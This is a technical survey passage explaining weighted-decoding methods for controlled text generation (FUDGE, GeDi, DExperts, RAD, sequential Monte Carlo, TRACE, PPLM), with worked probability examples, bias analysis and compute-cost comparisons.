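The first factor is the probability that the finished text will have the attribute if this token comes next. A classifier that judges only the words already present would give the wrong quantity, because the attribute also depends on the words still to come. For example, "The soup was cold, but" contains no praise, yet a positive ending is fairly likely.

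To estimate this factor, Yang and Klein train a classifier on the prefixes of each labelled text. A positive review that begins "The soup was cold, but the staff" gives the training examples "The", "The soup", "The soup was" and so on, all labelled "positive". Some negative reviews also begin with "The soup was", so the classifier receives the same prefix with both labels. Its best prediction for a prefix is the share of texts beginning with that prefix that have the attribute.

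This allows FUDGE to favour words that prepare for a later one. On the space topic, it wrote about a "mysterious ship" that would land on Earth. "Ship" was not on the topic list, but "Earth" was, and the ship leads easily to a mention of Earth. In a poetry test, a line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables, "clear" would have made sense but come too early, and FUDGE produced "pretty clear".

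The poetry test needed three classifiers, for metre, rhyme and the end of the sentence. FUDGE adds the logarithms of their probabilities to the base model's logits, which is the same as multiplying the probabilities. Multiplying them is correct only if the three properties are independent given the text so far, which Yang and Klein assume.

For topics, a single classifier takes the prefix and one word w from the list and estimates whether w will appear in the rest of the text. Adding the log-probabilities of all N listed words would favour texts that contain every one of them. FUDGE instead adds

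(λ / N) · Σⱼ log P(wⱼ appears later | prefix, token)

which corresponds to requiring about λ of the words, chosen at random. Yang and Klein set λ to 4. In practice λ is a control strength: raising it to 8 increased the number of related, unlisted words per text from 0.59 to 0.76, but perplexity also rose, from 40.7 to 56.5.

The classifier has to score each candidate separately, so FUDGE considers only the base model's 200 most probable tokens. This is an approximation, since a token outside the 200 can't appear however well it suits the attribute. It seems to do little harm, at least for topics. With 100, 200 and 400 candidates, the texts contained 0.54, 0.59 and 0.61 related words on average.

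### A worked example

Suppose the base model is continuing "The soup was", the text should be positive, and only four tokens can come next. Each classifier score is the estimated probability that the finished text will be positive.

| Token | Base probability | Classifier score | Product | Rescaled | Rescaled with cubed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delicious | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.196 | 0.454 |
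| cold | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.326 | 0.233 |
| terrible | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| on | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.435 | 0.311 |

The products add up to 0.46, which is the probability of a positive text before steering, the denominator P(a | prefix) from the derivation. Dividing each product by 0.46 gives the rescaled probabilities.

"Delicious" becomes almost twice as likely, but "cold" and "on" are still more likely. Bayes' rule should give this result, because half of the texts that continue with "on" turn out positive, so there is no reason to avoid them. A control strength of 3, which cubes the scores, puts "delicious" first and nearly eliminates "terrible". It also makes "on" less likely than it was without steering, although the word is neutral.

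A bonus of 5 for "delicious", as in Hafez, would raise its probability to 0.943. The bonus would not change the probability of "terrible" relative to "cold" and "on".

### GeDi: two labels instead of a classifier

A classifier for FUDGE can be small, but a large one would be slow if it had to read every candidate. GeDi, by Krause and colleagues, gets scores for the whole vocabulary from a class-conditional language model, which it runs twice at each step. One run has the label for the wanted attribute, a, and the other has the label for its opposite, ā. Each run gives a probability for every possible next token. If both classes are equally common in the training data, Bayes' rule turns these into the probability that the text belongs to class a:

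P(a | x₁, …, xₜ) = P(x₁, …, xₜ | a) / [P(x₁, …, xₜ | a) + P(x₁, …, xₜ | ā)]

By the chain rule, P(x₁, …, xₜ | a) is a product with one factor per token. GeDi stores the product for the earlier tokens and multiplies it by each candidate's factor. The training labels described whole texts, so in principle the result is also a prediction about the finished text, as in FUDGE. GeDi then raises the result to a power ω, the control strength, and multiplies it by the base model's probability.

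Krause and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a model trained on film reviews and the opening "The party was":

| Next token | Probability with positive label | Probability with negative label | Score for positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| amazing | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| awful | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| cinematic | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5 |

Used directly, the model would favour "cinematic", an odd description of a party. GeDi gives that word a neutral score because it is equally common in both kinds of review. The general reason is simple. Suppose a token's probability is s · u with the positive label and s · v with the negative one, where s reflects the style of film reviews and u and v reflect sentiment. Then s cancels:

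s · u / (s · u + s · v) = u / (u + v)

Only what both classes share cancels in this way. If the positive reviews in the training data discussed family films more often than the negative ones, words about families would still count as positive.

In long texts this formula stops being useful. Suppose that each of the first 49 tokens is 1.2 times as probable with the positive label as with the negative one. Together they make the text about 7,600 times as probable with the positive label, and no single token can change the verdict. A 50th token that is nine times as probable with the positive label gives a score of 0.99999, and one that is nine times as probable with the negative label still gives 0.9988. Krause and colleagues solve this by normalising for length, replacing each probability of the text with its t-th root:

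P(a | x₁, …, xₜ) = P(x₁, …, xₜ | a)^(1/t) / [P(x₁, …, xₜ | a)^(1/t) + P(x₁, …, xₜ | ā)^(1/t)]

The two scores in the example become 0.555 and 0.534. They are still close, which helps explain why GeDi uses such large exponents (ω = 30 for sentiment and 150 for topics). With ω = 30, the first token has an advantage of about 3.3 to 1 over the second, compared with 1.04 to 1 without normalisation. However, the normalised scores are no longer true probabilities, and the effect of a single token shrinks as the text grows. At the 200th token, the same calculation gives an advantage of only about 1.35 to 1.

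GeDi also filters the candidates. It ranks them by attribute score and keeps tokens from the top until their reweighted probabilities add up to at least 1 − ρ. For sentiment, ρ is 0.7, so the kept tokens need to total only 0.3. In the soup example with cubed scores, "delicious" reaches 0.454 by itself, so the filter would remove everything else. Because the filter uses rank, small differences between scores matter less.

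Krause and colleagues trained one model to cover several topics. Each training text begins with "true" or "false" and the name of a topic, where "true" means that the topic fits the text. GeDi contrasts "true" with "false" as before. Topic names are ordinary words that already occurred in the pre-training data, so a user can try a topic that was never used as a label. A model trained on science, sports and business could steer text towards space, fire or history.

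### DExperts: adding and subtracting logits

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, also contrast two language models but skip the step of computing a class probability. They fine-tune one small model, the expert, on text with the attribute and another, the anti-expert, on text with its opposite. The next-token probabilities are

softmax(z + α · (z⁺ − z⁻))

Here z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, and α is the control strength. A logit differs from the logarithm of the token's probability only by a constant that is the same for all tokens, so the formula is equivalent to

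P(token) · (P⁺(token) / P⁻(token))^α

after rescaling. Liu, Sap and colleagues used α = 2 against toxic language and α = 3.2 for positive sentiment. Changing the sign to −3.2 steers towards negative sentiment with the same two models.

The ratio can pick up signals that no word list would contain. After "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", a model trained on toxic comments gives "her" more weight than "his". Neither word is offensive, but "her" suggests violence in this context.

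GeDi and DExperts weight the same evidence differently. In the party example, GeDi's scores with ω = 1 make "amazing" 1.8 times as likely relative to the neutral "cinematic", and "awful" a fifth as likely. Because a probability can't exceed 1, GeDi can at most double a token's probability relative to a neutral one unless ω is larger, but it can reduce it without limit. The DExperts ratio is 9 for "amazing" and 1/9 for "awful", so its effect is equally strong in both directions. DExperts also uses only the next token's probabilities, not a running product, so it doesn't need to normalise for length.

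A classifier score of 0.9 corresponds to a ratio of 0.9 to 0.1, or 9. If the scores for the soup came from an expert and an anti-expert, the ratios would be 9, 1, 1/9 and 1. The probability of "delicious" would then be 0.555 with α = 1 and 0.920 with α = 2.

Such large factors could make a very unlikely token likely, even if it makes no sense. DExperts therefore discards the base model's unlikely tokens before it applies the ratio. In their tests, Liu, Sap and colleagues kept the smallest set of tokens with a total base probability of at least 0.9. The experts can reorder these tokens but can't restore the discarded ones.

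The expert against toxicity learned from non-toxic comments, which came from the same website data as the toxic ones. Its main purpose is to make the style of online comments cancel, as the style of film reviews does in GeDi. Where no suitable non-toxic text exists, the base model can take the expert's place, which gives

softmax((1 + α) · z − α · z⁻)

This version needs only examples of what to avoid. But the base model and the anti-expert differ in style as well as toxicity, so the subtraction also removes some harmless features of comments. Liu, Sap and colleagues think this weaker contrast explains why the text was less fluent and less varied.

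### RAD: steering by reward

*Reward-Augmented Decoding* introduces RAD, which returns to scoring candidates one by one. Its attribute model is GPT-2 Small with a new output layer that gives a single number between 0 and 1, the reward. RAD takes the base model's k most probable tokens, 20 or 50 in the paper's tests, and computes

softmax(z + β · ρ)

where ρ contains the reward for each of the k possible continuations and β is the control strength. This multiplies each token's probability by e^(β·ρ) before rescaling.

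As in FUDGE, the model learns from unfinished texts. If the whole text has the label r̂ and the prediction after t tokens is rₜ, the training loss for a text of l tokens is

[1 · (r₁ − r̂)² + 2 · (r₂ − r̂)² + … + l · (rₗ − r̂)²] / (1 + 2 + … + l)

Later predictions get more weight, so in a text of three tokens the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Squared error is lowest when each prediction equals the average label of texts that begin with the same tokens, so the reward estimates much the same thing as FUDGE's classifier. The labels can also be fractions, such as the share of readers who found a comment toxic.

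The reward model is unidirectional, so adding a token doesn't change its activations for earlier tokens. RAD can cache those activations and process only the new token for each candidate.

With the classifier scores from the soup example as rewards and β = 10, RAD raises the probability of "delicious" to 0.886. Because RAD exponentiates the rewards, the relative weight of two tokens depends on the difference between their rewards, whereas in FUDGE it depends on the ratio. If two tokens score 0.02 and 0.01, FUDGE doubles the first token's probability relative to the second's, but RAD with β = 10 increases it by only about 11%. RAD's weighting has the same form as SEA's target for whole responses, except that RAD applies it one token at a time.

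### What each method needs

The methods differ in the models and data that someone has to supply.

| Method | Attribute model | Training data in the original tests |
|---|---|---|
| Word bonus (Hafez) | Lists of words with scores | None for the lists themselves |
| FUDGE | One or more small classifiers | 10 million texts sampled from GPT-2, for poetry and topics; English text with formality labels, for translation |
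| GeDi | One class-conditional model, run with two labels | Film reviews, comments with toxicity labels, or news articles sorted by topic |
| DExperts | Two fine-tuned language models | About 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic comments, or about 4,000 film reviews for each sentiment |
| RAD | One reward model | 2 million comments with toxicity labels, or millions of product and film reviews |

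Developers can partly choose how much labelled text to use. Liu, Sap and colleagues also trained an expert and an anti-expert on small samples with about 650 toxic comments, and the pair still reduced toxicity about as much as GeDi. FUDGE needed no human labels for poetry and topics, because a program can check whether a line rhymes or a word appears.

FUDGE's classifier reads plain text, which can further simplify the training data. To make a Spanish-to-English translation system more formal, Yang and Klein needed only English sentences labeled for formality. PPLM's classifier reads the base model's hidden vectors, and here the base model takes Spanish input. Training that classifier would have required Spanish sentences with both formal and informal English translations, so Yang and Klein had to machine-translate their English data into Spanish before they could test PPLM.

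The attribute model usually has to split text into the same tokens as the base model. GeDi and DExperts combine probabilities token by token, so their vocabularies must match. FUDGE's classifier must also share the base model's tokenisation. RAD can work without a match. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* reports tests that combine a GPT-2 reward model with LLaMA, a Meta model family that splits text differently. It suggests that the mismatch may have distorted the rewards and recommends a small reward model from the same family as the base model.

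Weighted decoding can work with only a few of the model's probabilities. Krause and colleagues, and Liu, Sap and colleagues, steered GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface, which returned only the 100 most probable tokens at each step, with their log-probabilities. Both groups reweighted those 100 and excluded the rest. Krause and colleagues called the interface once for every token, adding the chosen token to the text each time. They also raised ω from 30 to 90, because steering has to be more aggressive when there are fewer candidates. PPLM could not have run on GPT-3 because it needs hidden states and gradients, which the interface did not provide.

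## What the fixed base distribution allows and prevents

Weighted decoding can only redistribute the probabilities that the base model assigns. With a perfect attribute model, reweighting them one token at a time is enough to produce exactly p(x | a), the distribution that controlled generation aims for. But attribute models are imperfect, and two common adjustments, raising the control strength and shortening the list of candidate tokens, move the output away from that distribution.

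### When reweighting is exact

By the chain rule, the probability of a text given the attribute is also a product of steps:

p(x | a) = p(x₁ | a) · p(x₂ | x₁, a) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, a)

FUDGE uses Bayes' rule to write each token's probability given the attribute a as the base model's probability for the token times p(a | x₁, …, xₜ) / p(a | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). Multiplying these probabilities over all n tokens cancels each denominator with the numerator from the step before, except the first denominator, p(a). The product is p(x) · p(a | x) / p(a), which is Bayes' rule for the whole text.

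This result requires an exponent of 1, the whole vocabulary as candidates, and a correct score for every unfinished text. The correct score is an average over everything the base model might write next:

p(a | x₁, …, xₜ) = Σ p(continuation | x₁, …, xₜ) · p(a | whole text)

Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, call this average the expected future potential. They note that token-by-token sampling is exact when it uses this quantity, but that there are usually too many continuations to compute it.

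The classifier must also average over continuations that the base model would write. FUDGE's poetry classifiers came close to this because they learned from text that GPT-2 had generated. A classifier trained on film reviews instead averages over the ways film reviews tend to continue.

Even exact sampling from p(x | a) preserves the base model's preferences. Any two texts with the attribute keep their relative probabilities, so if most of the base model's positive restaurant reviews are clichés, most of the steered ones will be too. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) shows that, for a binary attribute, p(x | a) has the smallest KL divergence from the base model of any distribution that produces only texts with the attribute. That divergence is log(1 / p(a)). About 7 in 1,000 GPT-2 texts contain "US", so a model that always uses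 the word has a divergence of at least 5.0. For "Vampire", which appears in about 9 in 100,000 texts, the minimum is 9.3.

### Rare tokens and rare texts

Suppose one token would almost guarantee the attribute. It has an attribute score of 0.99 but a base probability of only 0.00001, and every other token has a score of 0.01. The control strength then makes an enormous difference:

| Exponent on the score | Weight of the wanted token | Weight of all other tokens | Probability of the wanted token |
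|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000099 | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.0000098 | 0.0001 | 8.9% |
| 3 | 0.0000097 | 0.000001 | 91% |
| 4 | 0.0000096 | 0.00000001 | 99.9% |

If the scores are correct, the token's probability should be 0.1%. Only 1% of the texts that continue with another token have the attribute, but those tokens are so much more common that they account for 99.9% of all the texts that have it. An exponent of 3 overrides this and makes the model write a token it would otherwise write once in 100,000 times. Each further unit of the exponent multiplies the token's odds by 99, so a strength that barely matters at one position can determine the choice at another.

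Truncation has the opposite effect. In a vocabulary of 50,000, the average probability is 0.00002, so a token with half that probability will usually fall outside FUDGE's 200 candidates, and no exponent can restore it. The remaining candidates in this example all have the same score, so reweighting them has no effect at this step. Yang and Klein name this cut-off and the classifier's errors as the two reasons FUDGE can't guarantee the attribute.

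Reweighting can produce rare texts more easily than rare tokens, because small changes in token probabilities multiply across a text. If reweighting doubles the probability of each of ten tokens, the ten-token text becomes 1,024 times as probable. GPT-2 alone completed none of 154 Shakespeare couplets with the right metre, rhyme and sentence ending, whereas FUDGE succeeded with 44%. Yang and Klein suggest that the difficult constraint may have pushed FUDGE towards text that is less probable under GPT-2, which would explain why its lines were more varied than GPT-2's.

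### Choosing a token without looking ahead

Suppose two first tokens, A and B, are equally likely, and an acceptable ending follows A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9. A filter that removes unacceptable tokens at the second position does not affect the first, so half of the finished texts begin with A. Out of 1,000 drafts, rejection sampling would keep 50 of the 500 that begin with A and 450 of the 500 that begin with B, so the exact split among acceptable texts is 10% A and 90% B.

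The filter produces too many texts that begin with A and then have to take an ending that is unlikely under the base model. A test of attribute accuracy would not detect this error, because every text from the filter is acceptable. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Fed says" and a ban on words of more than five letters. The filter allowed the tokens "mortg" and "infl" because they were short enough, but their obvious completions break the rule. One output then split the word as "infl- ation". An approximation of exact sampling instead produced a text about buying debt and whether this was "the top of a wave".

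An attribute classifier that scores only the words so far has a similar weakness. FUDGE's classifier instead predicts whether the finished text will have the attribute, but it still makes errors.

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) measures how far such errors move the output from the exact distribution. In one test, GPT-2 Medium continued "I bought this" as a one-star review. In another, a small model trained on children's stories had to write 15 tokens leading up to a given 10-token ending. The table shows KL divergences, which would be zero for an exact sampler. The divergence from output to target is high when a method writes texts that should be rare, and the divergence from target to output is high when it misses texts that should be common.

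| Method | Reviews, output to target | Reviews, target to output | Given ending, output to target | Given ending, target to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, predictor trained as in FUDGE | 1.01 | 0.77 | 60.93 | 19.85 |
| Reweighting, predictor trained by contrast | 0.55 | 0.47 | 23.93 | 8.87 |
| Separately trained language model | 0.72 | 0.57 | 13.27 | 4.90 |

Contrastive training raises the predictor's score for texts from the target distribution and lowers it for texts that the current predictor scores too highly. This training roughly halved the error on reviews. All three methods were much less accurate when the text had to lead to a particular ending. Sentiment shows in many words and permits many continuations, but very few sentences fit naturally before ten fixed tokens, so the predictor has to be far more precise.

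### Control strength and fluency

Most systems use an exponent λ above 1 because users want a stronger effect than Bayes' rule gives. This does not sample from the sharper distribution over whole texts that is proportional to p(x) · p(a | x)^λ.

Suppose two unfinished texts both have a score of 0.5. Half of the first text's continuations have probability 1 of being positive and half have probability 0, while every continuation of the second has probability 0.5. For λ = 3, the sharper distribution depends on the average of the cubed probabilities, which is 0.5 for the first text and 0.125 for the second, so it favours the first by 4 to 1. Token-by-token decoding instead cubes the average, which gives 0.125 for both texts, so it treats them as equal. The same discrepancy affects RAD, which exponentiates a predicted average reward.

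Text becomes less fluent as control gets stronger. Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, found this in PPLM, FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts. They attribute it to control applied at the wrong positions. In their example, PPLM continues the prompt "The potato" while being steered toward a military topic. At low strength, it wrote about European vegetables. At three times that strength, it called the potato one of the world's "first war weapons" and soon repeated the word "war". Without steering, GPT-2's top candidates after "the world's first" included "vegetables" and "crops", but steering put "war" at the top.

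Their method, CAT-PAW, adds a regulator that adjusts the steering strength at every position. The simpler version adds up the base model's probabilities for a list of attribute words, divides the total by a threshold, and multiplies the exponent λ by the result. With a threshold of 0.01, a total of 0.02 doubles the exponent and a total of 0.001 cuts it to a tenth. In the potato example, CAT-PAW produced "major crops" where PPLM had produced text about weapons, and mentioned the British navy later, where GPT-2 already assigned "army" and "navy" high probabilities. When the goal is to avoid toxic language, a high total for the listed words strengthens the steering away from them.

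To measure the trade-off, Gu and colleagues varied the control strength and fitted a line through the values of perplexity and positive sentiment. For FUDGE, the regulator reduced the slope from 72.5 to 17.7, so raising the average probability of positive sentiment by 0.1 increased perplexity by about 2 points instead of about 7. Across all four methods and two kinds of regulator, the slope fell to between 24% and 74% of its original value. The test used only two prompts, "My dog died" and "The food is awful", with 50 texts for each.

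A second version of the regulator learns which positions suit the attribute instead of using a word list. It mostly did worse, which Gu and colleagues attribute to noise in its automatically labelled training data. The word list has trouble with ambiguous words such as "tank" and "company" on the military topic. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that the method works only on tokens and can't handle a property like clickbait, which no word list captures. For topics and sentiment, CAT-PAW makes the output depend even more on the base model, because it steers most strongly where the base model was already likely to use the attribute's words and barely steers if those words are always improbable.

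Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Air-Decoding*, describe a more abrupt failure, which they call attribute collapse. Above a critical strength, fluency deteriorates so quickly that the text becomes unusable. They trace this to the large gap between the scores of attribute words and ordinary words. Their method compares a positive and a negative language model, much like GeDi. For the opening "The painting", they imagine these probabilities:

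| Next token | Positive model | Negative model | Original score | Score after compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.909 | 0.667 |
| of | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.461 |

The original score divides the positive probability by the sum of the positive and negative probabilities. It gives "good" a higher score than "of", although "The painting good" is a poor start to a sentence. Air-Decoding first replaces each probability P with −1 / ln P, which reduces large differences without changing the order of the probabilities. The score for "good" is then about 1.4 times the score for "of", down from 2.4 times.

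On GPT-2 Medium, Air-Decoding achieved 96.8% sentiment accuracy with a perplexity of 26.7, compared with 94.2% and 169.9 for GeDi in the same test. Zhong and colleagues also found that, at high strengths, about 10% of the 200 most probable tokens after steering were in the top 200 of both the base model and the attribute model. Without compression, only about 1% were, which left few words that suited both the sentence and the attribute. Diversity fell slightly as the strength rose.

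The example doesn't fully explain these results. Air-Decoding used exponents of 60 to 140, and at 140 an advantage of 1.4 to 1 at the first token grows to more than 10²² to 1. Compression alone can't protect "of" from a factor that large. Zhong and colleagues say they have not established the fundamental reason their method prevents the collapse.

*ECO Decoding* sets the strength from the entropy of the base model's and the classifier's distributions, computed over the top candidates. With e for either entropy, the exponent is

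α = 1 + 1 / (1 + e)

and each token's probability is proportional to

p(token)^α₁ · p(a | text with token)^(λ · α₂)

The exponent α₁ comes from the base model's entropy and α₂ from the classifier's. When the base model is certain of the next token, its entropy e is 0 and α₁ is 2, so its choice counts heavily. With an entropy of 3, α₁ is only 1.25. This suits ordinary sentences because function words tend to have low entropy, while nouns, verbs and adjectives leave more room for choice. But both exponents are always above 1, so the formula never reduces to Bayes' rule with λ = 1.

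In dialogue tests with a small model of 176 million parameters, the method raised FUDGE's accuracy from 77.0% to 81.0% for emotions and from 41.1% to 46.4% for dialogue acts, such as questions. Grammar scores barely changed. The benefit was much smaller on larger models. With Llama 2 7B and a different weighted decoding method, accuracy rose from 75.4% to 75.7%. In all these tests, the model chose the most probable token at each step, so the results show how well the method picks a single reply, not how well it preserves a distribution.

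### Training a model to match the exact distribution

Khalifa and colleagues start from the exact target distribution and train a copy of the base model to imitate it. Training draws texts from a sampling model and computes the ratio of each text's probability under the target to its probability under the sampling model. It then raises the text's probability in the copy in proportion to that ratio. Whenever the copy gets closer to the target than the sampling model is, it replaces the sampling model.

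The experiments covered 17 attributes, including single words, topic lists and sentiment classes. The trained models stayed closer to GPT-2 and repeated themselves less than models trained by standard reinforcement learning. For "very positive" text, a reinforcement-learning method with a KL penalty produced the same text 4,418 times in 10,000 samples. However, some of the new method's texts still lacked the target attribute after 30,000 steps. Rare attributes are hard to learn because the first samples come from the base model. If a word appears in 6 out of 100,000 texts, only about one sample in 17,000 is a useful example.

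Their approach can also control proportions, which token-by-token scores can't express. A GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia biographies wrote about women only 7.4% of the time. The target distribution that reaches 50% with the least change to the model makes every biography of a woman about 12.5 times as likely relative to the others. After training toward this target, the model reached 36.7%. When the target also required every biography to be about a scientist, 74.7% were, and 28.8% were about women.

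Like other kinds of fine-tuning, this approach needs a new training run for every attribute.

### Correcting the choices during generation

Sequential Monte Carlo leaves the base model unchanged and corrects for poor early choices while the text is still unfinished. It writes several texts in parallel, called particles, and repeats three steps:

1. Extend each text by one token, using weighted decoding or a filter.
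2. Multiply the text's weight by a correction. For a filter, this is the total base probability of the tokens that it allowed.
3. Draw a new set of texts in proportion to the weights, so that promising texts multiply and poor ones disappear.

In the example with A and B, about five of ten particles would start with A and five with B. At the second token, the filter allows 10% of the base probability after A and 90% after B, so the texts get weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Resampling then leaves an average of one text that begins with A and nine that begin with B, which is the exact split. Lew and colleagues describe this correction as hindsight, since it lowers the weight of a text that proves hard to continue. They estimate that the method takes about as much computation as beam search, partly because particles with the same opening can share cached results.

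The method becomes exact only as the number of particles approaches infinity. Loula and colleagues point out that, without resampling, the number of particles needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target distribution and the distribution that proposes the tokens. Resampling lowers this number considerably. In three of their four tasks, the method did no better without resampling than with it, even when it used ten times as many particles.

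Loula and colleagues tested the method on computer code, database queries, planning goals and molecules, using ten particles in the main comparison. For database queries, accuracy was 53.1% for the base model, 55.9% with a grammar filter, 59.7% with the weight correction as well, and 62.0% with the full method. The full method also checks whether a column belongs to the table in the query, which would take too long for every candidate token. Such extra checks rarely took more than about 30 milliseconds per token. On planning goals, accuracy rose from 6.3% for the base model to 41.9% with the full method, but the weight correction alone made no significant difference. Most of the improvement came from the extra checks and from resampling. They conclude that a filter's bias may matter less for code than for natural language.

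Zhao and colleagues extended the approach to attributes that a program can score only when the text is finished. They looked for stories that a classifier scores as more than 99% likely to be toxic, which are so rare that rejection sampling can need hundreds of thousands of drafts. Sequential Monte Carlo got close to the exact distribution when a learned predictor guided the resampling, but it needed many particles. When the same predictor was also used to choose the tokens, it needed orders of magnitude fewer, and resampling no longer made a difference. This agrees with the derivation above, because reweighting with an accurate predictor leaves little for resampling to correct.

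### Replacing the future with a simpler model

*TRACE Back from the Future* makes the sum over continuations computable by replacing the base model in that sum with a hidden Markov model. Such a model moves through a sequence of hidden states. Each state determines the probabilities of the next token and the next state, so the model's predictions depend only on its current state. TRACE trains the hidden Markov model once, on text from the base model.

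The attribute classifier also has to be simple. It assigns every token in the vocabulary a weight between 0 and 1, and the score of a text is the product of its tokens' weights. This lets TRACE work backwards from the end of the text and compute the average product over all possible futures for each hidden state. Suppose tokens have an average weight of 0.99 in a calm state and 0.90 in an angry state. If the state stayed the same for 20 more tokens, the expected scores would be about 0.82 and 0.12. A word that makes the angry state more likely therefore gets a lower score, even if the word is harmless.

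These averages don't depend on the text so far, so TRACE computes them once and stores them. During generation it only updates the probabilities of the hidden states, combines them with the stored averages and multiplies the base model's probabilities by the result.

On GPT-2 Large, the probability of getting at least one toxic text in 25 attempts fell from 25.4% to 2.6%. Perplexity rose only from 25.6 to 27.5, and diversity hardly changed. On Gemma 2B, a newer Google model, the probability fell from 23% to 2%. A new attribute takes about ten seconds to train once the hidden Markov model exists, and generation takes about 10% longer than without steering.

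The calculation is exact for the hidden Markov model but not for the base model, so quality depends on how well the hidden Markov model imitates it. Toxicity was slightly higher when the hidden Markov model learned from 1 million texts instead of 10 million. The classifier multiplies weights and ignores word order, so "bad" lowers the score equally in "bad" and "not bad". *TRACE Back from the Future* confirms that neural classifiers predict toxicity better than this one, but TRACE still produced less toxic text than GeDi and FUDGE, which use neural networks. This suggests that a good estimate of the future text can matter more than a good classifier.

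The best results also involve deliberate departures from Bayes' rule. TRACE trains its classifier on scores that are stricter than the original toxicity scores. An optional second adjustment during generation lowers the probability of toxic text further, to 1.6%, with a perplexity of 29.8. This second adjustment acts as a control strength setting and brings back the same trade-off with fluency.

### Whether gradients escape the bias

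Gradient-based control can reach words that weighted decoding would miss. PPLM changes the cached keys and values, so it can raise the probability of related words that are on no word list. It narrows the candidates only after steering, so a token from outside GPT-2's original top 200 can become a candidate. Yang and Klein cite research showing that careful changes to a language model's internal state can, in principle, make it produce arbitrary text.

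PPLM's safeguards pull the result back towards the base model, but geometric fusion keeps it much less close to that model than exact conditioning does. If the updates raised the rare token's probability in the earlier example to 50% and left the others in proportion, fusion would still give it about 24%, compared with 0.1% under Bayes' rule. The KL penalty also discourages such a large change. Khalifa and colleagues see the number of safeguards PPLM needs, which also include reranking and early stopping, as a sign of how delicate the balance is.

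Loosening these ties strengthens control but makes the text worse. The potato that became a weapon came from PPLM, whose internal changes had made an improbable word likely. In the sentiment test by Gu and colleagues, PPLM also had the steepest slope of the four methods, at 136.7. The slopes are not strictly comparable, because PPLM sampled from 10 tokens and the others from 100 or 200.

Methods that revise a whole draft usually include the base model's log-probability in their energy function. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (2023) describes the resulting target as a distribution related to the base model's, with more probability on texts that satisfy the constraints. A perfect sampler for such an energy would therefore have the same bias as exact weighted decoding. COLD is also limited by truncation, because it picks its final words only from the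 base model's top candidates, even if the gradients favour other words.

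## Computing cost: operation counts and timings

An unsteered language model makes one forward pass for each token it generates, and steering adds computation. PPLM's extra passes run through the base model, so they take more computation as the base model gets larger. Weighted decoding usually does its extra computation in a separate, smaller model, and the amount doesn't depend on the size of the base model.

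### Operations per token

*Reward-Augmented Decoding* estimates the amount of computation with two standard approximations. A forward pass takes about 2N arithmetic operations per token, where N is the number of non-embedding parameters, and a backward pass takes about twice as many.

With ten updates, PPLM makes ten forward and ten backward passes, then one more forward pass to sample from. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, this is 10 + 20 + 1 = 31 times the arithmetic of unsteered generation. Published figures are lower because they use other assumptions. Krause and colleagues count a backward pass as one forward pass and arrive at 20 extra passes. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* puts PPLM at four times the base model's computation because it assumes a single update. With three updates, PPLM's setting for topics, the total is 3 + 6 + 1 = 10 times the arithmetic of unsteered generation.

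PPLM also slows down as the text grows, because it changes the stored keys and values of earlier tokens. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers, and each stores a 1,280-number key and a 1,280-number value per token, so the cache grows by 92,160 numbers with every token. After 256 tokens, updating the whole cache requires gradients for about 23.6 million numbers. The five-token window that PPLM uses for topics limits this to 460,800.

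A standard discriminator processes each candidate token separately, so scoring GPT-2's whole vocabulary takes 50,257 passes for each token generated. GeDi needs two. If both used the same architecture, GeDi would need about 25,000 times fewer passes. It has a larger output layer, but Krause and colleagues note that the hidden layers account for most of the computation in a Transformer.

In practice, the gap is much smaller. FUDGE scores only 200 candidates, and its classifier is an LSTM, a small recurrent network that needs far less computation than a Transformer. Krause and colleagues also tried an LSTM, with 600 hidden units, and used it to score the whole vocabulary in batches. It was only slightly slower than GeDi but used more memory. Its control was also weaker: a separate classifier found the intended sentiment in 73% of its texts, compared with 96% for GeDi.

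| Method | Extra work for each generated token |
|---|---|
| PPLM, ten updates | 10 forward and 10 backward passes of the base model |
| Discriminator on the whole vocabulary | 50,257 passes of the discriminator |
| FUDGE | 200 passes of a small classifier |
| GeDi, DExperts | 2 passes of a smaller language model |
| RAD | 20 or 50 passes of a small reward model |

### PPLM against GeDi and FUDGE

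Krause and colleagues timed GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) as it generated texts of 256 tokens on a single Nvidia V100, a data-centre GPU. The last two columns follow from their measurements.

| | Seconds per token | Relative to unsteered | Time for 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.060 | 1 | 15 seconds |
| GeDi | 0.095 | 1.6 | 24 seconds |
| PPLM, ten updates | 3.116 | 52 | 13 minutes |

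GeDi's added computation is close to what one would expect from the model sizes. Two passes of a model with 345 million parameters should add about 46% to the computation of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the measured increase was 58%. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, the same two passes would add only 0.4%. PPLM's added computation would remain the same multiple of the base model's, which is much larger for GPT-3. Krause and colleagues judged that PPLM would be prohibitively slow on GPT-3 even with full access to the model.

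PPLM took longer than the 31-fold estimate suggests, probably in part because the cache grows. The estimate also leaves out the soft embedding that GPT-2 must process for PPLM's classifier at each update, which is another likely reason. Selecting from batches of ten passages, as Dathathri and colleagues did, further raises the computation per usable text.

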